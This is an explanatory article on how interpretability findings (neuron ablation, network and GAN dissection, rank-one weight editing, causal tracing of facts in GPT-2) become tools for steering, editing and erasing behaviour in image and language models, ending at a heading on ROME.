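# How interpretability findings become tools for editing and controlling AI models

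## What it means to find something inside a network, and what it means to change it

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work on the inside. A neural network computes its output from a very large set of stored numbers that nobody writes by hand. Developers design the training process that produces the network's capabilities, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. Interpretability researchers try to recover these mechanisms by looking for the parts of a network that carry an object, a fact, a concept or a skill. Since the late 2010s, many of their findings have also provided ways to change the model, because the experiment that tests such a finding also alters what the model does.

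### The parts of a network

A language model given the words "The capital of France is" has to supply the next one. It first turns each token, which is a word or a piece of one, into a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, each list has 768 entries. The lists then pass through a series of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small, and each layer updates them. The model uses the last token's list after the final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should be among the most probable.

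The numbers in these lists are activations. They depend on the input and last only until the run ends. Weights are the stored numbers, set during training, that each layer uses to transform what it receives. Replacing France with Italy in the input changes the activations but not the weights. A single entry in one of the lists is called a unit, or neuron. A researcher can read or overwrite its activation on any input.

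Nearly all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between words. At the position of "is", the model's starting list contains nothing about any country, so attention heads at that position look back over the earlier words and copy in what they need from "France" and "capital". The feed-forward part, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each word separately. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, every MLP neuron *j* has a key vector *k_j* and a value vector *v_j*. For an incoming list *x*, the neuron and the whole block compute

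*s_j* = σ(*k_j* · *x*), and MLP(*x*) = *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + …

where σ is a simple non-linear function. The neuron becomes active when the input matches its key, and it then adds its value to the output. For this reason many researchers treat the MLP as a memory: some keys respond to "capital of France", and their values push the output towards "Paris". Both attention and the MLP add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which makes it possible to ask how much any one part contributed and to take that contribution out again.

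Concepts do not always line up with single units. A neuron may respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and a network can represent many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a weighted mixture of units. Suppose a network has two units with activations (5, 5), and the direction for "French" is (0.6, 0.8). The reading along the direction is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Adding ten times the direction changes the activations to (11, 13) and the reading to 17. Subtracting seven times the direction from the original activations leaves (0.8, −0.6), and the reading is zero although neither activation is. The network does not contain the coefficients that define these directions, so researchers need a separate method to find them. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express activations as a large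 set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers disagree about how much this tool is needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that plain MLP neurons give as sparse a description as these learned features do.

### Three kinds of finding

A researcher who reports finding "where the model keeps the capital of France" could mean that some part of the network correlates with the concept, that this part causes the answer, or that it is the only part that causes it. Each claim is much stronger than the one before, and evidence for one does not establish the next.

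Correlation is the easiest to show. The usual method is a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's activations, such as whether a sentence is about France. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to language models that encode linguistic properties their task does not require. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points to probes that score well on a direction even though pushing the activations along it does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

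To show a cause, the researcher has to interfere. Ablation sets chosen activations to zero or to an average value. Patching copies them in from another run: in an example that Sharkey and colleagues give, activations from "the capital of Italy is" go into a run on "the capital of France is", and the researcher watches whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, set out the standard measure, the indirect effect:

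IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂))

Here *x* is the prompt, *m* is a number read off the output, such as the probability of "Paris", and *z* is the part under test. Its natural value is *z*₁, and the researcher changes it to *z*₂.

The result depends heavily on the choice of *z*₂. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small Qwen model ten questions about capitals, each with two possible answers, and picked out twelve influential neurons. Setting them to zero cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons did almost nothing. By the usual standard, these neurons cause the answer. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the lead barely moved, because the values hardly differ from question to question. The answer depends on these neurons being active at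 roughly their usual level, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they store which city is the capital.

Ablation can also understate a component's importance. When a researcher removes one component, later components sometimes compensate within the same run. This is called self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes that a component's causal importance depends on what else remains available. Ablations also differ in strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses a scale where 1 leaves a neuron's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 inverts it. Common ablations fall at different points on this scale depending on the data, so two researchers who both report having "removed" a neuron may have changed its signal by quite different amounts.

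The hardest claim to support is that a part is the only cause, and recent evidence goes against it in several cases. Yavuz followed up on a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability research company. A large Qwen model answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but with 18 neurons removed it answers "Simba", the intermediate step in the reasoning. Yavuz built similar two-step questions for three smaller models, chose twelve neurons for each question, and tested all 4,096 subsets of every group. Four to eight neurons, depending on the model, were enough to change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Among the questions where the full group could change the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third.

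Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They searched for small subnetworks that could do this with every other connection set to zero, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two subnetworks, each with under 4% of the model's connections and only 96 connections in common, both reached 100% accuracy. Deleting either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. A researcher who had found only one of them would have had good reason to call it *the* circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. Their experiment directly shows only that each subnetwork is sufficient when it runs alone, but that is enough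 to undermine most claims to have found the only place where a model performs a task.

### The causal test is a small edit

The second term in the formula for the indirect effect describes the original network with one part forced to a new value. To show that a part causes a behaviour, a researcher has to build this altered model and run it. If the hypothesis is right, the altered model's behaviour differs from the original's in the way the researcher predicted. For instance, to show that certain units in an image generator produce trees, a researcher switches those units off, and the generator then draws scenes without trees.

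In an MLP, it is simple to turn an experimental ablation into a permanent edit. Neuron *j* contributes *s_j v_j* to the output, where *s_j* is its activation and *v_j* is its output weight vector. Forcing *s_j* to zero ablates the neuron for a single run. Replacing the stored *v_j* with zeros has exactly the same effect on every later run, and produces new weights that anyone can save and share. ROME, a method for rewriting single facts, also edits the stored weights of an MLP.

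*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a small language model into about 10,000 simple pieces that add up to the original. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes one piece that responded to the eyes of typed emoticons, such as the colon in a sad face. The researchers rewrote it by hand so that it pushed the output towards the letter "o". Without any further training, the model then completed every emoticon as a shocked face.

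### Four kinds of change

Later work uses this step for four purposes, which are easy to confuse because the output on a test prompt can look the same for each.

In steering, the operator adds a vector to the model's activations while it runs, as in the toy example where the "French" reading rose from 7 to 17. The weights don't change, so removing the vector restores the model's original behavior.

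Knowledge editing changes a selected fact in the stored model. After a successful edit, the model might name Lyon as the capital of France however the question is phrased, and still name Rome as the capital of Italy. Sharkey and colleagues consider editing a fact harder than deleting one, because the editor has to replace the old fact with a specific new one.

Concept erasure makes a concept impossible to recover from a model's representations, or keeps it out of the model's output. The simplest version sets the "French" reading to zero on every input. Methods differ in how they find the directions to remove and in what they can guarantee afterwards.

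Capability removal aims to make a model unable to do something, such as explain how to produce a biological weapon. A model that refuses to give the explanation may still be capable of giving it. Much of this work is called unlearning, a term that originally meant removing the influence of particular training data and now covers removing unwanted knowledge and skills in general.

Steering a model and removing a capability from it require different findings. Steering requires only a direction that causes the behaviour, even if other directions could cause it too. Removing a capability requires finding something close to the only part of the network that can perform the task, because if two separate subnetworks can each perform it, disabling one may leave the capability mostly intact.

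### From experiment to tool

An ablation that works on a few prompts in a laboratory is not yet a practical tool. Its effect must also last, generalise, leave other behaviour intact and be hard to reverse.

An intervention on activations lasts for one run, so the operator must reapply it each time or build it into the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts a steering vector into lasting edits to the weights of individual attention heads and MLP neurons. The edits for safety and truthfulness fell mostly on a few heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. This suggests that some behaviours can be changed by editing far fewer components than others.

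Generalisation means that the change holds on inputs the editor never tried. In Yavuz's experiment with two-step questions, the effects of the chosen neurons carried over to rewordings of the same question but were much weaker on other two-step questions. That would be close to ideal for editing a single fact, but a failure for a tool meant to change how the model reasons in two steps. Joshi and colleagues warn more generally that an ablation can suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but fail to suppress it on different kinds of prompts.

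The third requirement, specificity, is how well an edit leaves unrelated behaviour alone. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it on standard benchmarks of model capabilities. They also want interpretability methods to compete with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples), not only with one another. Specificity is hard to achieve when units and directions serve several concepts. The emoticon edit had side effects about as low as those of fine-tuning, though fine-tuning still did somewhat better. Orgad and colleagues favour such targeted repairs but say they are not yet fully practical.

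How hard a change is to reverse matters most when someone wants to restore the old behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to mechanisms a model already has, so training a model to refuse harmful requests may be easy to undo with more fine-tuning or an intervention on its activations. Removed knowledge can also return after a little further training, which researchers call relearning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, lists relearning among the further checks it recommends. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them.

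### A line of descent

David Bau's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, joins the first three steps, all by Bau and colleagues, into one programme. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) traces the three parameter-decomposition methods at the end.

- 2017: network dissection (David Bau and colleagues)
- 2018: GAN dissection (Bau and colleagues)
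- 2020: rewriting a generative model (Bau and colleagues); iterative null-space projection (Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues)
- 2022: ROME (Kevin Meng and colleagues)
- 2023: LEACE (Nora Belrose and colleagues); activation addition (Alexander Turner and colleagues)
- 2024: the refusal direction (Andy Arditi and colleagues)
- 2025: attribution-based parameter decomposition (Dan Braun and colleagues); stochastic parameter decomposition (Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues)
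- 2026: adversarial parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues)

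## Units in image models: finding what they stand for and switching them off

The first methods of this kind worked on image networks, where units are easier to inspect than in language models. Most image networks of the 2010s were convolutional. In these networks, each layer slides a set of small filters across the picture, and each filter is one unit. A filter repeats its calculation at every position, producing a grid of activations called an activation map. If a unit responds to trees, its map has high values where the trees are, and a researcher can check this by laying the map over the picture.

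### Scoring a unit against a concept

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turned this check into a score that a computer can calculate for every unit and every concept. The team needed images in which people had already marked the concepts, so they merged five existing collections. Bau puts the merged collection at more than 60,000 images and more than 1,000 concepts, from colours and materials to dogs and wheels.

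The procedure starts by running the network on all these images and recording a unit's activation at every position. The researchers set a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. An activation map is much coarser than the picture, so they enlarge it to the picture's size by interpolation, and then mark every point above the threshold. Finally they compare the marked area *M_k* of unit *k* with the outline *L_c* of concept *c*:

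IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M_k* ∩ *L_c*| / Σ |*M_k* ∪ *L_c*|

IoU stands for intersection over union. It is the area that the two shapes share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Identical shapes score 1 and shapes that never touch score 0. Here is a made-up picture of 16 cells, with the unit's activations on the left and a T on the right wherever the picture shows a tree:

```
0  1  7  9        .  .  .  T
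0  2  8  6        .  .  T  T
1  0  3  7        .  .  T  T
0  0  1  2        .  .  .  T
```

With a threshold of 5, the unit marks five cells. The tree fills six cells, four of which the unit marked. The union is 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 cells, so the score is 4/7, or about 0.57. The formula sums over the whole collection, so mistakes on other pictures also lower the score. If the unit also marks three cells of a green awning in a second picture that has no trees, the score falls to 4/10.

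Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. This cutoff is stricter than it looks, because the activation threshold keeps all scores low. If a unit marks 0.5% of positions and a concept covers 10% of the pixels, the unit scores only about 0.05 even when every position it marks lies inside the concept.

To check the labels, the researchers showed people the image patches that activated each unit most and asked whether the label described them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, partly because the labels had to come from the collection, which had few words for the simple patterns that early units respond to.

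A high score might mean little if random mixtures of units matched concepts equally well. To test this, the researchers rotated the 256 units of that AlexNet layer into 256 random mixtures. The rotation loses no information, and a network that reverses it afterwards classifies images exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual units, which made single units a reasonable place to intervene.

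### From overlap to cause

A high overlap is only a correlation. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether such units matter to a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer responds to airplanes, although the training labels name only scenes, such as runways and hangars.

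For each kind of scene, the researchers set units to zero one at a time to find which ones mattered most for recognising it. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy across all 365 scenes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy.

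These numbers show that the units matter for the classifier's answer. But a classifier outputs only the name of a scene, so a researcher who turns off the snow unit cannot see whether this removes snow and nothing else. With a network that generates images, the researcher can see the effect in the image.

### Dissecting a generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that compete during training. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator can make new pictures on its own. The GANs in this research take no text prompt, and each draws one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms.

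*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) scored the units of such generators in much the same way. Generated pictures have no hand-drawn object outlines, so a separate segmentation network supplied them. The paper also replaced the fixed 0.5% threshold with the one that made each unit most informative about the concept. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34, even though the tables differed greatly in colour, shape and the angle from which they were seen.

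In a generator the activation comes before the picture, so a researcher can change it and see what the remaining layers draw. Let *U* be a set of units, *r* the activations of all other units, and *f* the layers that turn activations into a picture. The two interventions are

ablation: *x_a* = *f*(0, *r*)

insertion: *x_i* = *f*(*k*, *r*)

where *k* is the units' average activation in places where the object is present. The average causal effect of the units on concept *c* is the difference between the two results:

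ACE = E[*s_c*(*x_i*)] − E[*s_c*(*x_a*)]

Here *s_c* is 1 where the segmentation network finds the concept and 0 elsewhere, and E averages over many pictures and locations. If forcing some units on produces trees at 30% of the tested locations, and forcing them off leaves trees at 5%, the effect is 0.25. *GAN Dissection* also divides this effect by how common the object normally is, so that rare objects can be compared with common ones. If trees usually cover 10% of the picture, the effect becomes 2.5.

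The units with the best overlap do not always have the largest effect, because overlap measures where a unit is active, while the effect depends on what later layers do with it. A unit could be active over every tree and still have almost no effect if later layers hardly use it. Another unit might respond only to trunks, and so overlap poorly with whole trees, yet the later layers might draw no tree without it. Units also work together, so the best set of 20 need not consist of the 20 best single units.

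There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, far too many to test. The researchers instead gave each unit a number between 0 and 1 that set how strongly the intervention applied to it. They started with values proportional to the overlap scores, then adjusted them by gradient descent to increase the causal effect, with a penalty that kept the values low. They chose the 20 units with the highest values to switch on or off.

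### Removing flaws and trees

The simplest use was repairing obvious visual flaws, or artifacts, in pictures. Some units were most active in pictures that had them. To find these units, the researchers looked at the ten pictures out of 1,000 that most activated each of the 512 units in one layer. They flagged 20 units whose pictures looked wrong, and the whole process took about ten minutes.

They then set those 20 units to zero and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs (lower is better). It fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time, and the picture with random units removed 49.9% of the time. The improvement therefore depended on which units were removed. However, the researchers measured the distance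 on pictures that strongly activated the flawed units, so the gain applies to bad pictures and not to the generator's typical output. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account, gives a fall from 52.87 to 32.11 for this test, which is a similar relative improvement (39% compared with 37%).

The 2020 study removed trees from generated church scenes by setting 20 of the generator's units to zero. These were the units with the highest overlap with trees, not those with the largest measured effect. Across 10,000 random pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This suggests that the generator computes trees and buildings at least partly separately. Bau compares the result to a joke by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin about a man who loses his "mother neurons" and can no longer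 describe his mother, but can still describe her red dress.

Nearly half of the tree pixels survived, so the 20 units were not the only source of trees. In the same study, the activation of one unit in a kitchen generator predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window, yet the generator often draws large windows when that unit is inactive. Other units can apparently produce them too, much as Chen and colleagues found two nearly separate subnetworks for one task in GPT-2.

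Bau and colleagues also built a painting program that uses these interventions. The user picks a concept such as "dome" and brushes over part of a generated picture. The program activates 20 dome units there, and the later layers generate a dome that fits the building. An eraser sets the units to zero.

### Chairs that stay and doors that do not appear

Some objects were harder to remove than others. In a model that generated images of conference rooms, switching off 20 units per concept removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but it made tables and chairs smaller and sparser and rarely removed them. The difficulty also varied with the scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms.

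*GAN Dissection* suggests that an object is hard to remove when nearly all the training pictures of a room include it. Conference rooms nearly always have chairs and bedrooms nearly always have windows, so the generator may never have learned to draw those rooms without them. A simpler explanation is that such objects involve more units than the researchers switched off. In a living-room generator, 65 units of a single layer matched sofas, and in a dining-room generator, 31 matched tables or parts of tables. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

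Inserting objects also had limits. In the church generator, the 2020 study activated the same 20 door units at every position in 10,000 pictures. A door often appeared on buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and its size, angle and style suited the surrounding wall. Activating the units in trees or sky had almost no effect.

*GAN Dissection* followed the inserted door signal through the later layers. The change grew as it moved forward and peaked eight layers later, but it grew much more near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore combine the door signal with the activations around it. The paper left open how these layers suppress a misplaced door.

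The formula for insertion, *f*(*k*, *r*), already implies this, because the picture depends on the other activations *r* as well as on the units under test. "Door units" is shorthand for units that produce a door where the surroundings support one. This dependence on context helps someone painting a realistic church, because the generator handles the details. But a unit that works in one context may do nothing in another, so an editor has to test it across contexts before relying on it. To get a door in the sky, the editor would have to change the rule, which is stored in the weights.

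### The unlit lamp

In 2022, text-to-image models such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had trouble drawing a normal bedroom with the lamps off. Prompts for unlit lamps tended to produce lit ones or a bedroom that was dark all over, possibly because captions rarely mention that a lamp is off. By contrast, a GAN that drew bedrooms had a single internal variable that controlled the brightness of the lamps.

In *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) found that variable with a search that took very little computation. They generated 12 bedrooms with StyleGAN2, a later GAN, picked one in which a lamp lit up a wall, and marked the patch of reflected light by hand. Then they set each of the generator's 5,120 channels to zero in turn and measured how much the marked patch changed. They used the channel that changed the patch most as their light switch. They marked the wall instead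 of the lamp because they wanted a channel that controls how light spreads through the room.

Turning the channel up brightened the lamps realistically, but turning it down often left an unnatural dark patch over the lamp. The researchers solved this by training a second network on pairs of pictures that differed only in that channel. They reversed half of the pairs, so that the network had to turn the bright picture into the normal one. The second network could dim lamps in real photographs, which the original GAN could not reproduce accurately. It was therefore the best tool for switching lamps off, and the channel was useful mainly for generating unlimited training examples.

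The channel also changed all the lamps in a room together, so the researchers had to restrict it to one region of the picture to change a single lamp. They measured only switching lights on, because a photograph with every light off would have been black. The comparison with prompting was informal and somewhat favored the GAN, since generating only bedrooms is much easier than generating any image from text.

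### The same request today

Many recent models still don't reliably produce an unlit lamp when prompted for one. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, list "an unlit lamp on the table" among the requests that often go wrong. They gave six image models pairs of prompts, one asking for something and one ruling it out, and used automatic detectors to score how strongly it appeared in each picture. The difference between the two scores is close to 1 if a model follows the negation perfectly and 0 if the negation changes nothing. The difference was below 0.04 for three open-weight models, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and about 0.09 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image.

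The detector results overstate the failure somewhat. People who judged pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image found clean successes in 6.2% of pairs, compared with 0.5% for the detectors. But the same people saw the unwanted thing in 87.3% of the pictures whose prompts had ruled it out.

A request for an unlit lamp negates an attribute of an object while keeping the object itself. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models on requests of this form, such as "a non-red cup", and counted any picture without a cup as a failure. Accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% for ordinary prompts to 31.3% for negated ones. Across all the types of attribute and relation tested, nine of the eleven models did worse on a single negated statement than on a single ordinary one. Neither study covers closed image models released in 2026, so the newest of these may handle unlit lamps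 better.

The units have also changed. Most current image models are diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it into a picture over several steps, and many are built from transformers. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) found that in five such models, setting a few top-ranked channels to zero sharply degraded the pictures, while zeroing the same number of low-ranked channels had little effect. Zeroing channels in these models may therefore ruin the picture instead of removing one object.

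*DifFRACT* (2026) uses learned features instead of raw channels. It trains small replacement networks, called transcoders, to express the computation in a model's MLP layers as separate features, then scales a feature up, down or below zero while the model generates an image. The researchers ran ten such experiments on FLUX.1, and people labelled the images without knowing which came from altered runs. But what the researchers treat as a single feature is often a group of two to six that are active on the same tokens.

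## Rewriting one weight matrix to change a rule or a fact

To make the church generator put a door in the sky, an editor has to change its weights, and a single layer can hold more than a million of them. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived a formula for which weights to change and by how much. Later researchers adapted it to image classifiers and language models.

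### A layer as an associative memory

A weight matrix *W* turns an input vector *k* into an output vector *Wk*. In the early 1970s, researchers proposed using such a matrix as an associative memory, in which the input is a key and the output is the value stored under it. If the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the matrix

*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + …

returns every value without error. (The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and a column times a row gives a whole matrix.) Multiplying *W* by *k*₁ gives exactly *v*₁, because every other term contains the product of two perpendicular keys, which is zero.

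A matrix with 512 inputs has room for only 512 perpendicular keys. If a layer stores more pairs than that, the keys overlap and the matrix can only fit them approximately. The derivation assumes that training has found the best fit. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix *K*, and the values as the columns of *V*. The *W* with the smallest total squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖² then satisfies a standard equation:

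*WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ

Now suppose an editor wants the key *k*∗ to return a new value *v*∗. The new matrix *W*′ must satisfy *W*′*k*∗ = *v*∗ exactly, and among all the matrices that do, it should have the smallest error on the stored pairs. This is least squares with a constraint, and the usual method of Lagrange multipliers adds one term to the equation:

*W*′*KK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + *Λk*∗ᵀ

Here *Λ* is a vector still to be found. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *V*. With *C* = *KK*ᵀ, this leaves

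(*W*′ − *W*)*C* = *Λk*∗ᵀ, and so *W*′ = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

Multiplying by *k*∗ and requiring the answer *v*∗ then gives

*Λ* = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗)

The top of this fraction is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer returns now. Every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, *C*⁻¹*k*∗, so the change is called a rank-one update. The factor *C*⁻¹ reduces the change along directions that the stored keys use heavily. The method is practical because the formula does not include the stored values, and nobody can list everything a network has learned. The editor needs only *C*, and can estimate it once from a sample of ordinary inputs and reuse it for every edit.

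For example, let *W* be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let the stored keys be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The editor wants to change *W* so that it returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0).

```
C = [2  1]     C⁻¹k∗ = (2/3, −1/3)     Λ = (−3/2, 3/2)
    [1  2]

W′ = [1  0]  +  [−1   0.5]  =  [0  0.5]
     [0  1]     [ 1  −0.5]     [1  0.5]
```

The new matrix returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), as required. It returns (0.5, 0.5) for (0, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) for (1, 1). Each of these two outputs has moved by a squared distance of 0.5, so the total drift is 1. Leaving out *C* and making the change along *k*∗ alone would give a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). That matrix preserves the output for (0, 1) but returns (0, 2) for (1, 1), a squared drift of 2. The formula halves the total drift by spreading it across both keys, and no other matrix that stores the new pair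 exactly has a smaller total drift.

### Hats on horses

In an image generator, a key describes what is at one position of the picture, such as the top of a tower, and the value describes the shapes to draw there. In a typical layer that Bau and colleagues describe, the key has 512 numbers, and the value has 2,304 numbers that cover a 3×3 patch of positions. The same key matches similar places in many pictures, so changing its value affects all of them.

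A real layer also applies non-linear steps after the multiplication, so the exact formula for *Λ* no longer holds. Bau and colleagues kept the direction *C*⁻¹*k*∗ and found *Λ* by gradient descent.

Users of the editing program don't need to know this mathematics. To put hats on horses, a user copies a helmet from a rider in one generated picture, which supplies the new value, and pastes it onto a horse's head in another, which supplies the key. The user then marks the heads of a few more horses. The program computes the update direction from the marked heads, so the edit applies to horses' heads in general. About eight seconds later, on a single graphics card, the generator draws horses of various breeds and poses wearing hats.

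Restricting the direction of the change improved the results considerably. The researchers replaced domes with pointed spires in 10,000 generated churches and measured how much the rest of each picture changed, on a scale where 0 means no visible difference. Their method changed 92% of the dome pixels, with a difference of 0.02 elsewhere. Training the same layer without the restriction changed 81%, with a difference of 0.29, and training all the generator's weights changed 41%, with a difference of 0.36. Harder edits worked less well. When the new rule replaced domes with trees, only 49% of the dome pixels changed. In a generator of faces, the method raised the share of smiling faces only from 78% to 84%. Some alternatives produced more smiles but altered the rest of the face much more.

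The researchers also compared the method with switching off units, or setting their outputs to zero. Their church generator sometimes drew text resembling stock-photo watermarks. In 1,000 pictures they counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units that best matched the text removed all those in the middle but left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left 4 and began to distort the buildings. A rank-one edit removed all the watermarks, with few other changes. The edit's target was a single picture from which zeroing units had removed the watermark.

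A weight edit can also reverse a relation between two objects. In a model that generates images of kitchens, adding a window to a wall also adds a reflection to a shiny table. The researchers took 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the windows were bright, and swapped the bright and dim reflections within each pair to create target images for the edit. After a rank-one change to one layer, adding windows made the reflections weaker. Switching off units can remove a window or a reflection, but it cannot make adding a window weaken the reflection.

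### Wooden wheels on cars

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) applied the same update to image classifiers in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. Suppose a classifier fails to recognise cars with wooden wheels. A developer could train it further on pictures of such cars, but it might still fail on scooters and trucks with wooden wheels. Making the network treat any wooden wheel as it treats an ordinary one would be better.

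The editor starts with one photograph of a car and makes a copy in which the wheels are wooden. Both pictures go through the network. The keys are the activations that enter the chosen layer at the wheel's position in the altered picture. The values are the activations that leave the layer at the same position in the original. After the edit, the layer's response to a wooden wheel is close to its response to an ordinary wheel, and later layers use that response as their input. The procedure uses no class labels, so the new rule is not specific to cars.

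In a test on real photographs, Santurkar and colleagues tried to improve a classifier's recognition of vehicles on snowy roads. Their only example was a picture of a police van in which they had replaced the road with a snow texture. The edit reduced errors on several other kinds of vehicle, while fine-tuning on the same example did not help. On 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, where the new rule might do harm, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, a loss of three images.

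A second test used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "iPod" on a teapot, CLIP may classify the teapot as an iPod. The researchers edited one layer so that the written word produced the same values as a blank patch. An edit based on one example corrected every such error in their small test set. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of the errors, but it usually harmed performance elsewhere, such as accuracy on pictures of real iPods.

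### Tracing a fact through a language model

In a picture, the user can point to the horse's head or the wheel, and that position identifies the key. A fact in a language model has no visible position. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing to find which internal states matter when a model recalls a fact. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is the Space Needle and the object is Seattle.

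Causal tracing runs the model three times. The clean run processes the normal prompt, and the researchers save every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's starting lists for the words "Space Needle", so the model has little information about which building the prompt means and "Seattle" becomes less probable. The restored run has the same noise, but the researchers put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the rest of the computation continue from there. Two differences summarise the result:

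total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

A state with a large indirect effect carries enough information about the Space Needle to restore much of the correct answer's probability, even though the noise still affects the other states.

The researchers applied this to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights in 48 layers, using 1,000 facts that it completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27% to a little over 8%. They expected states near the end of the prompt to matter, because the model computes its answer there. But they also found a strong effect much earlier, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. This effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring a single state recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the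 noise had removed.

They then separated the contributions of the MLPs and the attention heads. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They also tried restoring a state while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. The effect of the low-layer states therefore depends on the MLPs in the middle layers.

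Meng and colleagues proposed that when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, the middle MLPs add what the model has learned about the subject, and attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. Some prompts differ from the average pattern. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, for example, the important token is in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### ROME

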